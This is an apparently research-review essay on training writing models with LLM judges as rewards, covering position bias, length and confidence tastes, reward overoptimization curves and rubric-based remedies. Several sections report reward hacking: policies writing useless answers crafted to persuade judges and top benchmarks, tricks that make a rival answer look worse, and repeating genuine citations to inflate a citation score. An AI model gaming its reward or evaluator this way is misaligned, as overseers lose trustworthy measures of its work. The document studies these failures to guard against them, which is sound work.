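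Letting the judge declare a tie itself often makes its verdicts less consistent, though it seems to take less compute. When Zarei and colleagues added only an "equal" option, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first. Disagreement fell by 44% to 65% when the judge had the option and also wrote a short analysis of each summary before comparing them criterion by criterion. However, between 51% and 67% of the comparisons then ended as ties in both orders, and only 9% to 29% had the same winner twice. So many ties may be accurate, since the four summaries were similar, but they give a policy little to learn from. The study also has no human labels, so the more consistent verdicts may be no closer to what readers think.

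Feng and colleagues had their judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair, which reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16%. They argue that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. But the Open Rubric System's judge writes new criteria for each pair by design, and its accuracy fell when the criteria came from the prompt alone. Criteria written for one pair may capture what matters in that pair but make the verdicts harder to combine into a ranking.

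Voting over repeated verdicts reduces contradictions caused by chance. With eight drafts, three verdicts on each pair in each order would take 168 verdicts for one prompt. Repeating the question in the same order doesn't reduce position bias, so it makes sense to split the votes between the two orders, as Ou and colleagues do with two verdicts in each. On Feng and colleagues' hard pairs, a panel of three strong judges contradicted itself only 2% less often than its best member, and a panel of three weaker ones only 4% less often.

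*Writing-Zero* shows that voting may achieve little. With eight votes, its judge was 59.2% accurate on creative writing. Accuracy would have reached about 66% if the judge's errors had been independent from one vote to the next and equally likely on every pair. Requiring a draft to beat the reference in two votes instead of one raised Writing-Zero's score only from 8.29 to 8.35 on WritingBench and from 3.84 to 3.86 on the in-house test. Position bias and doubtful labels may explain some of the shortfall in accuracy, but much of it must come from pairs on which the judge makes the same mistake every time, which more votes cannot correct. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in two small open models, whose scores were stable over three runs but showed limited agreement with nine human raters.

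## Tastes that a judge passes on to the writer

More votes can't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time, and mistakes of this kind also do the most damage in training. To see why, split the reward for a draft into three parts:

r = q + b·f + ε

Here q is the draft's quality for its intended readers, f is the amount of some feature, such as length, and b is the strength of the judge's taste for that feature. The last term, ε, is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the feature. If longer stories are better for those readers, q already includes that benefit, so b measures only the judge's extra preference for length.

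### A taste for length in numbers

Suppose the policy writes four equally good lighthouse stories of 250, 290, 310 and 350 words. The judge adds one point for every 100 words, so b is 0.01 points per word. Its random error has a standard deviation of one point.

| Length | Distance from the mean | Advantage due to length |
|---|---|---|
| 250 words | −50 | −0.5 |
| 290 words | −10 | −0.1 |
| 310 words | +10 | +0.1 |
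| 350 words | +50 | +0.5 |

The random error is larger than any of these advantages, so the shortest story could easily rank first in a single group. Multiplying each draft's advantage by its distance from the mean length and averaging the four products measures how strongly the group pushes the policy towards longer stories. The judge's taste contributes (25 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 13, which is b times the variance of the lengths (0.01 × 1,300). The random error contributes nothing on average, but it typically adds or subtracts about 18 in any one group.

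Over 100 such groups, the taste contributes 1,300, while the random errors mostly cancel and total about 180 in either direction. If each group's update changes the logarithm of a draft's probability by a tenth of its advantage, and the spread of lengths stays the same, the taste makes the stories about 130 words longer and the random errors make them about 18 words longer or shorter. Averaging ten scores for each draft would cut the effect of the random errors by about two thirds but wouldn't change the effect of the taste.

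Padding raises the reward from this judge whenever 100 extra words lower the quality for readers by less than one point. The judge's taste for length also matters more as the policy improves, because good drafts differ less in quality, so length explains more of the difference in reward. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes this worse, because it can amplify the effect of even a very weak taste.

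### How a reward spread goblins

Even a very specific taste can spread through a commercial model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models developed a habit of putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The cause was a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. OpenAI compared drafts written for the same task, which is the comparison that matters in training, and in 76.2% of its datasets the reward tended to be higher for drafts with the creature words than for drafts without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

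OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures became more common without that prompt too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs in later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins in Codex, the company's coding tool. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data.

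OpenAI doesn't specify whether the reward came from a judge or a learned reward model, so the case isn't evidence for preferring either. It does show that a habit can outlast the reward that produced it. The goblins were easy to find by searching for the word, but a word search wouldn't reveal a taste for stories that explain their own symbols.

### Length and self-praise

Jia and colleagues looked for two such habits, excessive length and redundant explanation, in the policies they trained for *Writing-Zero*. In redundant explanation, a draft ends by justifying or praising itself. For example, a story about a lighthouse might close with a paragraph on how well it has captured the keeper's solitude.

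| Policy | Average length | Average explanation | Explanation as a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, learned reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Base model, pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Fine-tuned model, no reinforcement learning | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The learned reward model did much worse on both counts. The first two policies differ in length by 580 units (the paper doesn't state whether these are words, characters or tokens). Explanation makes up 359 of them, so self-praise accounts for more of the extra length than longer stories do. Training with the pairwise judge reduced explanation to below the level of the model fine-tuned on examples.

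A judge that writes a critique can note that a closing paragraph isn't part of the story, which may be why it resisted. But the first policy's answers had also partly turned into gibberish, which may have inflated its figures. The two policies trained from the fine-tuned model would have made a fairer comparison, but they aren't in the table. The training algorithm also differed, not just the source of the reward.

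Learned reward models can pick up a preference for longer text from people, as they might have from LitBench's votes if Fein and colleagues hadn't balanced the data. Judges and rubrics have the same weakness, as the lengthening drafts in SERL and in Ye and colleagues' medical experiment show.

### Confidence where doubt is due

Moonshot wrote rules to keep Kimi K2 from praising users or its own responses. One rule forbids opening a response with a compliment to the user or the question. Another forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good. A broader criterion calls for a single, well-defined answer when the user wants the model to choose.

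Moonshot warns that these rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. The ban on self-assessment covers phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the preference for one clear answer discourages replies that weigh several. Someone who asks whether to leave a steady job for a risky one may need to hear that it depends on their savings, but a firm "yes" could score higher under these rubrics.

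In this case b comes from the rubric, so even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would pass the taste on. A better rubric might help. Moonshot expects the model to overstate its certainty only occasionally but gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that a confident tone can outweigh a real fault when a model judges an answer. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer prompts that each set three formatting rules, such as a set number of paragraphs or certain keywords. For each prompt, they produced one answer that followed every rule and others that broke one, two or all three. They then rewrote the faulty answers in an authoritative tone and told two open models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, to judge only whether an answer followed the rules.

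Before the rewriting, the judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared the two or scored each one alone. After it, their comparisons became much less accurate when the faulty answer broke one or two rules, but their scores stayed about as accurate as before. The prompt had told the judges exactly what to look at, so a clear instruction isn't enough to remove this taste.

### A preference for machine-written prose

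A judge that rates machine prose above human prose is a further problem for a developer who wants to train a policy to write like a good human author. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes a test for this preference that Meta ran in September 2026. The researchers took published computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the introduction, and had a model write a replacement. A judge then compared the replacement with the original in both orders.

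In early tests, the machine-written replacements were two or three times as long as the originals, so Meta asked the models to stay within about 15% of the original length. The judges still preferred the replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Meta also had GPT-5.6 write grading criteria for each task, and the replacements scored higher on those criteria every time.

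Meta found that the rubrics tended to penalise human authors for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and surface fluency. For example, a writer may leave the details of an experiment out of an introduction because they belong later in the paper. A judge using a rubric that lists everything an introduction could mention will mark this as a fault.

Meta calls its remedy *expert-aligned rubrics*. A model writes the rubrics from a set of instructions, which Meta revises until the experts' passages score higher than the machine's. Meta then trains a policy against the rubrics, has the improved policy write new passages, and repeats the process to find the remaining weaknesses. In a first trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, the experts' passages in the validation papers initially scored an average of 4.2 points below the machine's. After seven rounds of revision, they scored 2.76 points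 above.

Meta then trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. A larger Qwen model judged the drafts during training, and GPT-5.6 graded the results. On a scale where the human originals score 10, the trained model scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. With the same method, the score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the next-best model scored 6.8. But the score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta attributes this partly to the limits of the Qwen judge.

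People made only 38 blind comparisons, all between the trained policy and the untrained one. Researchers judging sections from their own papers preferred the trained policy in 16 of 18, and readers of stories preferred it in 19 of 20. Such lopsided results are very unlikely to be chance, so training did improve the writing. But these comparisons didn't test the claim that the trained policy comes close to expert writing. That claim depends on Meta's rubrics alone, which Meta acknowledges may still favour its own model.

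The method also assumes the expert's passage is better. If it isn't, revising the rubric replaces one taste with another. Novaknown's account doesn't mention any human readers comparing the original sections with the replacements, so we don't know how often the judges' first preference was wrong.

A judge's taste for machine prose may sometimes be right. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-written reviews of academic articles beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons, as did an AI judge. A judge with that taste would have reached the same verdict as the editors. But thoroughness matters much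 more in a review than in a story, so the result may not hold for fiction.

By contrast, a teacher who had a language model grade the student reports in a university course concluded that it favoured AI-written ones even when they were worse (Fenollosa, 2025, *AI favors texts written by other AIs*). This is one person's judgement on one course, but Meta's rubrics are meant to prevent this kind of error.

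It helps to separate faults in the writing from the question of who wrote it. *Slop* is a common name for the poor writing that people associate with AI. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) gives a working definition and a taxonomy of it, which expert writers helped to validate by annotating 150 news articles. One of its examples is a human-written news article with several signs of slop. A judge that learned to penalise machine authorship would miss that article's faults, and it might penalise a good sentence for sounding like a model.

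Chakrabarty and colleagues made their training pairs from professional edits, which avoids much of this difficulty. An expert's introduction and a model's replacement differ in many ways, and a rubric could end up rewarding any of them, whereas an edited paragraph differs from its original only where a professional thought a change worthwhile. A reward model trained on these edits therefore has fewer irrelevant features to learn from.

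### A judge's own style and the loss of variety

A judge might also favour text written by its own model or a closely related one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge, but the range Meta published doesn't show which combination produced which result, so we can't tell whether the judges had this bias. A general preference for machine-written prose could explain the whole range.

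The simplest form of self-preference would do little harm in training. Suppose a judge adds one point to anything it recognises as its own model's work. If the policy is that model, every draft in a group gets the extra point, so the advantages don't change. The bias would distort a final test that compares the policy with a different model, because only the policy's work would get the extra point.

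A graded preference is more dangerous. Suppose the judge likes a draft better the more probable it finds the text, and the policy judges its own drafts. Let the reward be a tenth of the logarithm of the draft's probability, with no other differences in quality. If each update changes the log-probabilities by the full advantage, it raises every probability to the power 1.1 and rescales them to add up to one. A policy that starts with three possible endings for the lighthouse story would change like this:

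| Judge | Log entry | Storm | Sermon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Frozen copy of the policy, after 20 updates | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Current policy, after 20 updates | 69% | 28% | 3% |

The policy narrows faster when its current version is the judge, because each update also strengthens the judge's preference for the most likely ending. A frozen judge's preference stays the same. Real judges also respond to quality, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

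A policy can lose variety even when its judge has no such taste. Reinforcement learning favours the best drafts in each group, which itself causes some narrowing. A judge that reads only one or two stories at a time also can't detect that the policy has ended its last hundred stories with the same joke. Each story may deserve its high score, and the repetition is visible only when stories from different prompts are compared. In the formula, f describes a single draft, so no value of b can represent this kind of sameness.

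In his newsletter *AI #176 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a user who admired the first story that Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote, then found that it kept writing similar ones. Mowshowitz adds that most human authors do this too. One user's impression can't show what caused the repetition, and judges may not cause all of it. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute sameness in short creative texts to ordinary language-model training, which makes models favour safe, high-probability words.

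### Whether comparing makes a taste stronger

Wei and colleagues also claim that comparing drafts reduces reward hacking, including the taste for long answers. They cite earlier work for this but don't test it. Their reward suggests that they don't rely on comparison to control length. A draft gets +2 if it beats another from its group and −2 if it loses, but a poem or slogan that runs over its length limit loses up to 5 points. A poem that wins its comparison but is far too long scores −3, while a losing poem of the right length scores −2. They added the penalty because they had seen policies drift towards wordiness in short texts and towards too little content in long ones.

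Tripathi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In their second experiment, four open judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters evaluated pairs of chatbot answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the answer each judge had ranked lower, with instructions not to change the facts.

| Rewritten to be | Verdicts reversed when comparing | Verdicts reversed when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
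| More wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of tone. Many of the answers came from weak older models, and a rewrite by o3-mini may have made them clearer or better organised. A plain rewrite would have shown how many verdicts change because of such improvements, but the results include only the three styles. The judges also date from 2024 and gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

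On pairs of answers that followed all their formatting rules equally well, the judges' scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while their comparisons tied only 2% to 7% of the time. The scores were steadier than the comparisons largely because they rarely differed between answers. The frequent ties also suggest that the scores were rounded, since Tripathi and colleagues calculated each one as a probability-weighted average, and two such averages rarely match exactly. A developer who uses the unrounded averages as rewards, as Lee and colleagues did, would bring the judge's slight preferences back into the scores.

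A judge might add only a tenth of a point per 100 words to the four equally good stories from the earlier example. If it gives whole-number scores, all four get a 7 and the policy learns nothing. If it compares them and consistently picks the longer story, they get win-rate rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the same as if they differed greatly in quality. Comparison turns the same slight preference for length into a full-sized reward. It also magnifies slight differences in quality that coarse scores would miss, which is why comparisons can train a better writer.

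Scores may have another advantage over comparisons when one draft has a real fault. In the test with formatting rules, only the scores remained accurate. But those faults were easy to check for, and scoring works best on faults of that kind.

Meta's judges, by contrast, chose machine prose less often when they compared two sections than when they scored them against a rubric. The rubric was biased, so this shows that a poor rubric can introduce a stronger taste than comparing does, not that comparing is safer in general.

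The evidence therefore favours Tripathi and colleagues on drafts of nearly equal quality, which become more common as a policy improves. However, none of this evidence comes from an experiment that trained one policy on a judge's scores and another on the same judge's comparisons, then measured how long, confident or flattering their answers became. Developers who train on comparisons seem to expect some drift, since Moonshot, Ou and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all add separate controls on length. Comparisons do allow one precise control. Ou and colleagues count a win only between drafts of similar length, so the judge's taste in length has little effect on which draft wins. The same method would work for any feature that a program can measure, but overconfidence is much harder to measure than word count.

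## What happens when a model is trained against a judge for a long time

A developer can test for a known bias, such as a preference for long or confident text. The sceptics worry more about weaknesses that nobody has found yet. No judge is right about every possible text, so any judge with fixed weights will score some texts far too high. These texts may be very rare, but training searches for outputs with high rewards and makes the policy more likely to produce any it finds.

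Suppose a judge grossly overrates one draft in 100,000. A benchmark of 2,000 pairs will probably not contain such a draft, but a run of 5.3 million drafts, the size of DeepSeek-R1's, would produce about 50. If the other 15 drafts in a group all get the same ordinary score, GRPO gives the overrated draft an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, the largest possible in a group of 16. The policy then writes more drafts like it, so training has more of them to reinforce. On this view, a better judge only delays the problem, because real improvements become harder to find as training continues, and the judge's mistakes account for more and more of the reward still to be gained.

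### Reward up, quality down

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People are too slow and expensive to grade every stage of many training runs, so they used a large fixed reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained other reward models on its preference labels, optimised policies against those models, and tracked the fixed model's score as each policy moved away from its starting point.

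They measured that movement with the *KL divergence*, the average over the policy's own drafts of the logarithm of how much more probable each draft has become. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for the true reward as

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The first term is the gain from learning what the reward model gets right, and the second is the growing cost of learning what it gets wrong. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

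| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The gain peaks when ln d = α/β − 1 and is gone when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. The model reaches four fifths of the maximum gain by the time the KL divergence is a fifth of its value at the peak. The reward used in training keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that number won't see the gain shrink.

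The rise and fall are better established than the exact formula. The 2024 study measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found a similar curve for DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. The formula fitted those results much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

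The models in this experiment are old, and a model's scores were used as the "true" quality. The experiment shows what happens when a policy exploits the differences between that model and an imperfect imitation of it, but it can't show what happens when the policy finds a weakness they share.

### Judges that give only a score

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, repeated the design with modern judges in March 2026. GPT-OSS-120b, OpenAI's open reasoning model, took the place of the true reward. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges, Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to give the score directly. Others first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120b's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning, which mainly taught them to finish their verdicts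 in the right format.

Three policies, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, were then trained against each judge using GRPO with eight drafts per prompt. The longest runs lasted 1,200 steps and took about 120 hours. GPT-OSS-120b graded the policies on 1,000 requests not used in training.

Every run with a judge that gave only a score ended in severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the full 9 points from their own judge, while the scores GPT-OSS-120b gave them rose and then fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall.

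Liu and colleagues tried two remedies on that largest judge. The first was a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They tested it at four strengths, the largest 100 times the smallest, and the policy exploited the judge at every one. Gao and colleagues had also found that such a penalty did not measurably improve true reward.

The other remedy was to have GPT-OSS-120b write a rubric for each request. The judge was trained to score with these rubrics and was given them throughout the policy's training. Rubrics made the judge more accurate but didn't stop the policies from exploiting it. This bears on the argument for pointwise scores, because Gunjal and colleagues found their gains from rubrics by comparing finished policies, which doesn't show what happens if training continues.

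### Judges that reason

When judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters had learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120b's full reasoning, the policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply and did not decline. These runs succeeded by the same test that had revealed the problem in the other runs.

No one could have predicted this from the judges' accuracy. The table shows accuracy as agreement with GPT-OSS-120b on fixed answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

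| Judge | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120b's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14 billion, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, imitating short reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Worse hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8 billion, imitating medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning on average |
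| 4 billion, imitating full reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, imitating full reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The judge that agreed most with GPT-OSS-120b, the large one with rubrics, trained policies that performed poorly by the end. Three other judges had nearly equal agreement, at 85.9 or 86.0, but produced three different results. Razin and colleagues explained that accuracy can mislead when rewards hardly vary. Here it misleads for a different reason, which is that the test answers came from ordinary models that had not learned to exploit the judge's mistakes over a thousand training steps.

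Imitation made the difference, since the 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone failed like the judges that gave only a score. But policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the same reasoning still declined, though less severely. An untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge told to reason produced only small improvements.

### What the highest-scoring policy was writing

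Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers by the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, which had trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The answers were useless, because they didn't do what the user had asked and much of their text served only to persuade a judge that they deserved a high score. The policy used this strategy consistently. Its sudden improvement late in training probably came when it found a method that worked on almost any request.

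After seeing similar answers in early experiments, Liu and colleagues had already added an instruction to the judging prompt to look for answers crafted to win a high score and mark them down. They rewrote the prompt several more times to describe this particular pattern, but GPT-OSS-120b still failed to catch it.

The result on an outside benchmark is more worrying. Arena-Hard's creative writing section has 250 requests. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one by Gemini 2.0 Flash, whereas the training judge had scored answers one at a time. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120b but had no part in the training. After correction for style, the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. These rivals date from 2025, but each was far more capable than the policy.

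The judges that gave only scores had weaknesses that GPT-OSS-120b didn't share, so its evaluations showed that the policies were getting worse. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning and probably picked up its weaknesses too, so a policy that exploited those weaknesses scored well with both. Since GPT-4.1 also overrated the answers, some weaknesses must be common to several models. Reasoning therefore seems to have removed the easy mistakes and left the ones that an automated evaluator can't detect.

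The finding has limits. The policies trained from the two Qwen models didn't reach the same scores on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences in the starting models. GPT-4.1 is no longer a strong judge, and nobody has reported whether the best judges of late 2026 would accept the same answers. The study also trained on general requests, not specifically on requests for stories or letters.

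### Pairwise verdicts didn't prevent it

Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy on win-rate rewards, using two 8-billion-parameter judges that compared every pair of drafts. The judge without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120b on 90.0% of fixed pairs, and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Again, the policy trained with the simpler judge learned to exploit it, and its scores from GPT-OSS-120b fell. The policy trained with the reasoning judge received high scores from both that judge and GPT-OSS-120b, with answers designed to influence a judge.

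The second policy was even better at this than the one trained on scores. With the correction for style, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on a set of 500 difficult requests, mostly in software and mathematics. On the difficult requests, the score-trained policy had scored 39.1% and o3 scored 86.8%. Without the correction, the second policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on the difficult requests. Some of its tricks worked specifically on comparisons, by making the other answer look worse.

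Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores on the same hardware, so a run that takes 120 hours with scores would take 30 days with comparisons. Because of this, Liu and colleagues tried only one policy and one size of judge. Their experiment shows that comparisons don't prevent hacking, but it can't show whether they usually delay it or bring it forward. Motwani and colleagues found that comparisons were better at separating drafts of fiction, but a signal can separate drafts very well and still reward the wrong ones.

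### What a held-out score can establish

Many results on judge-trained policies come from a held-out judge that is also a language model. Kimi K2 scored 85.0% this way on the same creative writing benchmark, below the 89.6% for a policy whose answers were useless. People use Kimi K2 and would notice if it refused to write, so the comparison doesn't make its score false, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether a policy's answers are useful.

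A person could have told them apart in minutes. The easiest way to guard against this kind of failure is to read a few dozen answers before trusting a score. Reading works less well against subtler faults. A story that fits the judge's idea of literary prose may also impress a tired reader, though the pattern is easier to recognise after twenty such stories than after one.

Long training also doesn't always make the writing worse. Rubric Curriculum RL was still improving after 1,000 steps, and three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories. Its judge was a frozen copy of a small model, which should be easy to exploit. However, the method added criteria every 100 steps, which changed what the policy was rewarded for and may have left it less time to exploit any one criterion. The strongest sceptical claim, that enough training always exposes a weak point in the judge,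 is hard to refute because a sceptic can always reply that the run was too short. It is more useful to ask whether the writing gets worse within the number of steps a developer needs.

### How soon, and how badly

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studies 12 pairings of judge and policy. Before training, it measures each judge's skill by how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Policies hacked the more skilled judges less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between skill and the final level of hacking, though the 95% interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14). Within a family of models, policies also hacked the larger judge less.

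The judge's skill was a less reliable guide to when the hacking began (correlation 0.51, interval −0.18 to 0.92). The gap in capability between the policy and the judge had almost no correlation with the onset (0.15), although a common explanation is that hacking starts once the policy becomes nearly as capable as the judge. The study's 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. A developer can reasonably expect a better judge to limit the damage, but can't use the judge's skill to calculate how many training steps are safe.

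Newer judges make simpler mistakes too. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical conversations with rubrics, using either GPT-4o mini or the much newer GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then marked the policy's answers to new questions, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed. With either judge, the reward rose while the panel's scores fell.

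Much of the trouble came from what Fan and Yoon call *vacuous credit*, where a judge marks a criterion as met even though the answer lacks what the criterion requires. In one case, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ by region, but the judge still gave it credit.

To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 drafts in which a judge had marked a criterion as met, and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that met it but keep the general remarks. GPT-4o mini still marked the criterion as met 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini 69.8%. When general remarks were deleted instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the relevant content therefore did affect the verdicts, but only in a minority of cases.

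One such mistake can change what the model learns from a whole group. In the earlier example of four condolence letters, letter 2 was polite but lost five points because it recalled nothing specific about Elena. Suppose it says "I have so many memories of her" and the judge accepts that as a specific memory.

| Letter | Reward minus mean, correct verdicts | Reward minus mean, with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
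| 1 (the roses, no offer of help) | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| 2 (polite and general) | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| 3 (the roses, and a bright side) | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| 4 (the roses, an offer, too long) | +0.17 | +0.06 |

Training now favours the letter that contains no memory over all the others, and discourages letter 1, which contains nothing but memory. If this mistake is frequent, the policy will learn to mention memories without describing any, since vague sentences are easier to write than specific ones.

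### Two recent training recipes

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes several versions of a training recipe for one model. A generative reward model compared each draft with a fixed anchor answer on nine attributes and gave one of five verdicts, from strongly against to strongly in favour. In the first version, the policy's held-out rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the second, the rating levelled off early. In the final version, it rose throughout training and finished higher than in any earlier run.

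The developers added a length penalty and dropped a finer-grained reward based on the judge's probabilities, because that reward had come to be nearly at its maximum even for negligible differences. They also improved the model from which reinforcement learning started, so the better curve isn't due to the reward alone. The rating came from an in-house arena where people vote on model comparisons, so its reliability depends on the voters. Still, the report is evidence that developers can delay the collapse until after a useful run has ended, at least by that measure, and that doing so may take several attempts.

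A policy can learn to exploit an automatic check added to its reward. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) added a reward for the share of an answer's legal citations that refer to real statutes. With ordinary GRPO, the policy learned to raise that share by repeating genuine citations, without getting meaningfully better at applying the law. For example, an answer that cites four real statutes and one invented one scores 0.80. Citing each real statute three times raises this to 12/13, or 0.92, with the invented one still there. Changing the schedule of the extra reward during training reduced the repetition and raised the score for applying the law. This reward measured one narrow property, not a judge's opinion of the whole answer. The same thing could happen to writing if a developer rewarded, say, the share of sentences without a cliché.

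### Replacing the criteria as the policy changes

If a fixed judge is the problem, one response is to change the judge during training. Kimi K2's developers do this by updating its weights. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same judge but adds to its rubric.

The OnlineRubrics method starts from a rubric written by people. Such rubrics mostly list what a good answer should contain and leave out faults that nobody expected. At each step, the current policy writes eight drafts for a prompt and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the policy before any training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the drafts in pairs, notes differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the useful ones into new weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight extra criteria for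 that prompt. GPT-4.1 mini then marks the drafts against the old and new criteria together.

Suppose the policy has started ending its condolence letters with a sentence about how sincere they are, and the original rubric has no criterion against this. When o3-mini compares such a letter with one by the untrained policy, the extra sentence is an obvious difference, so the method can add a criterion about it before the pattern spreads.

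Rezaei and colleagues support the idea with a bound. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. The error in the direction of each update is then at most

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where the first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its weights. Every important criterion that the method adds lowers this limit. But the bound assumes that the judge marks each criterion correctly. It covers the self-praising letter, which exploits a gap in the rubric. It doesn't cover vacuous credit or the answers in Liu and colleagues' study, where the judge misjudges a criterion that it already has.

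OnlineRubrics improved the results of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy by up to 8% over using the human rubrics alone. Comparing the current policy with the previous step's policy worked about as well as comparing it with the untrained one, or better. This is a little surprising if the method works by catching new habits, because policies one step apart have nearly all the same habits. The gain may come mostly from more detailed criteria for each prompt.

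People wrote the original rubrics, but models judged the open-ended answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers to the held-out requests, and two of the four public benchmarks also use a judge. The other two, in science and mathematics, have fixed answers, so a policy can't raise its score through persuasive wording, but they test knowledge and reasoning rather than writing.

MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's own remedy, addresses the faults that OnlineRubrics does not fix. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three scores becomes the score for that criterion. After each stage of training, the method also rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to those that the policy often fails. To reward drafts that contain the facts, it requires that a separate small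 model be able to answer factual questions from the draft alone.

This raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points across different models compared with training against an unchanging judge. That gain is persuasive because the questions have known answers. The gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench's hardest conversations, which a judge has to grade. Checking whether required content is present could help with a criterion like "recalls something specific about Elena", but "would comfort her son" doesn't require any particular content.

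### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Rubric-ARM, which uses two 8-billion-parameter models. One writes a rubric for a prompt, and the other uses it to choose between two answers. Both earn a reward when the choice matches a recorded preference, so the first learns to write rubrics that lead the second to the right verdict.

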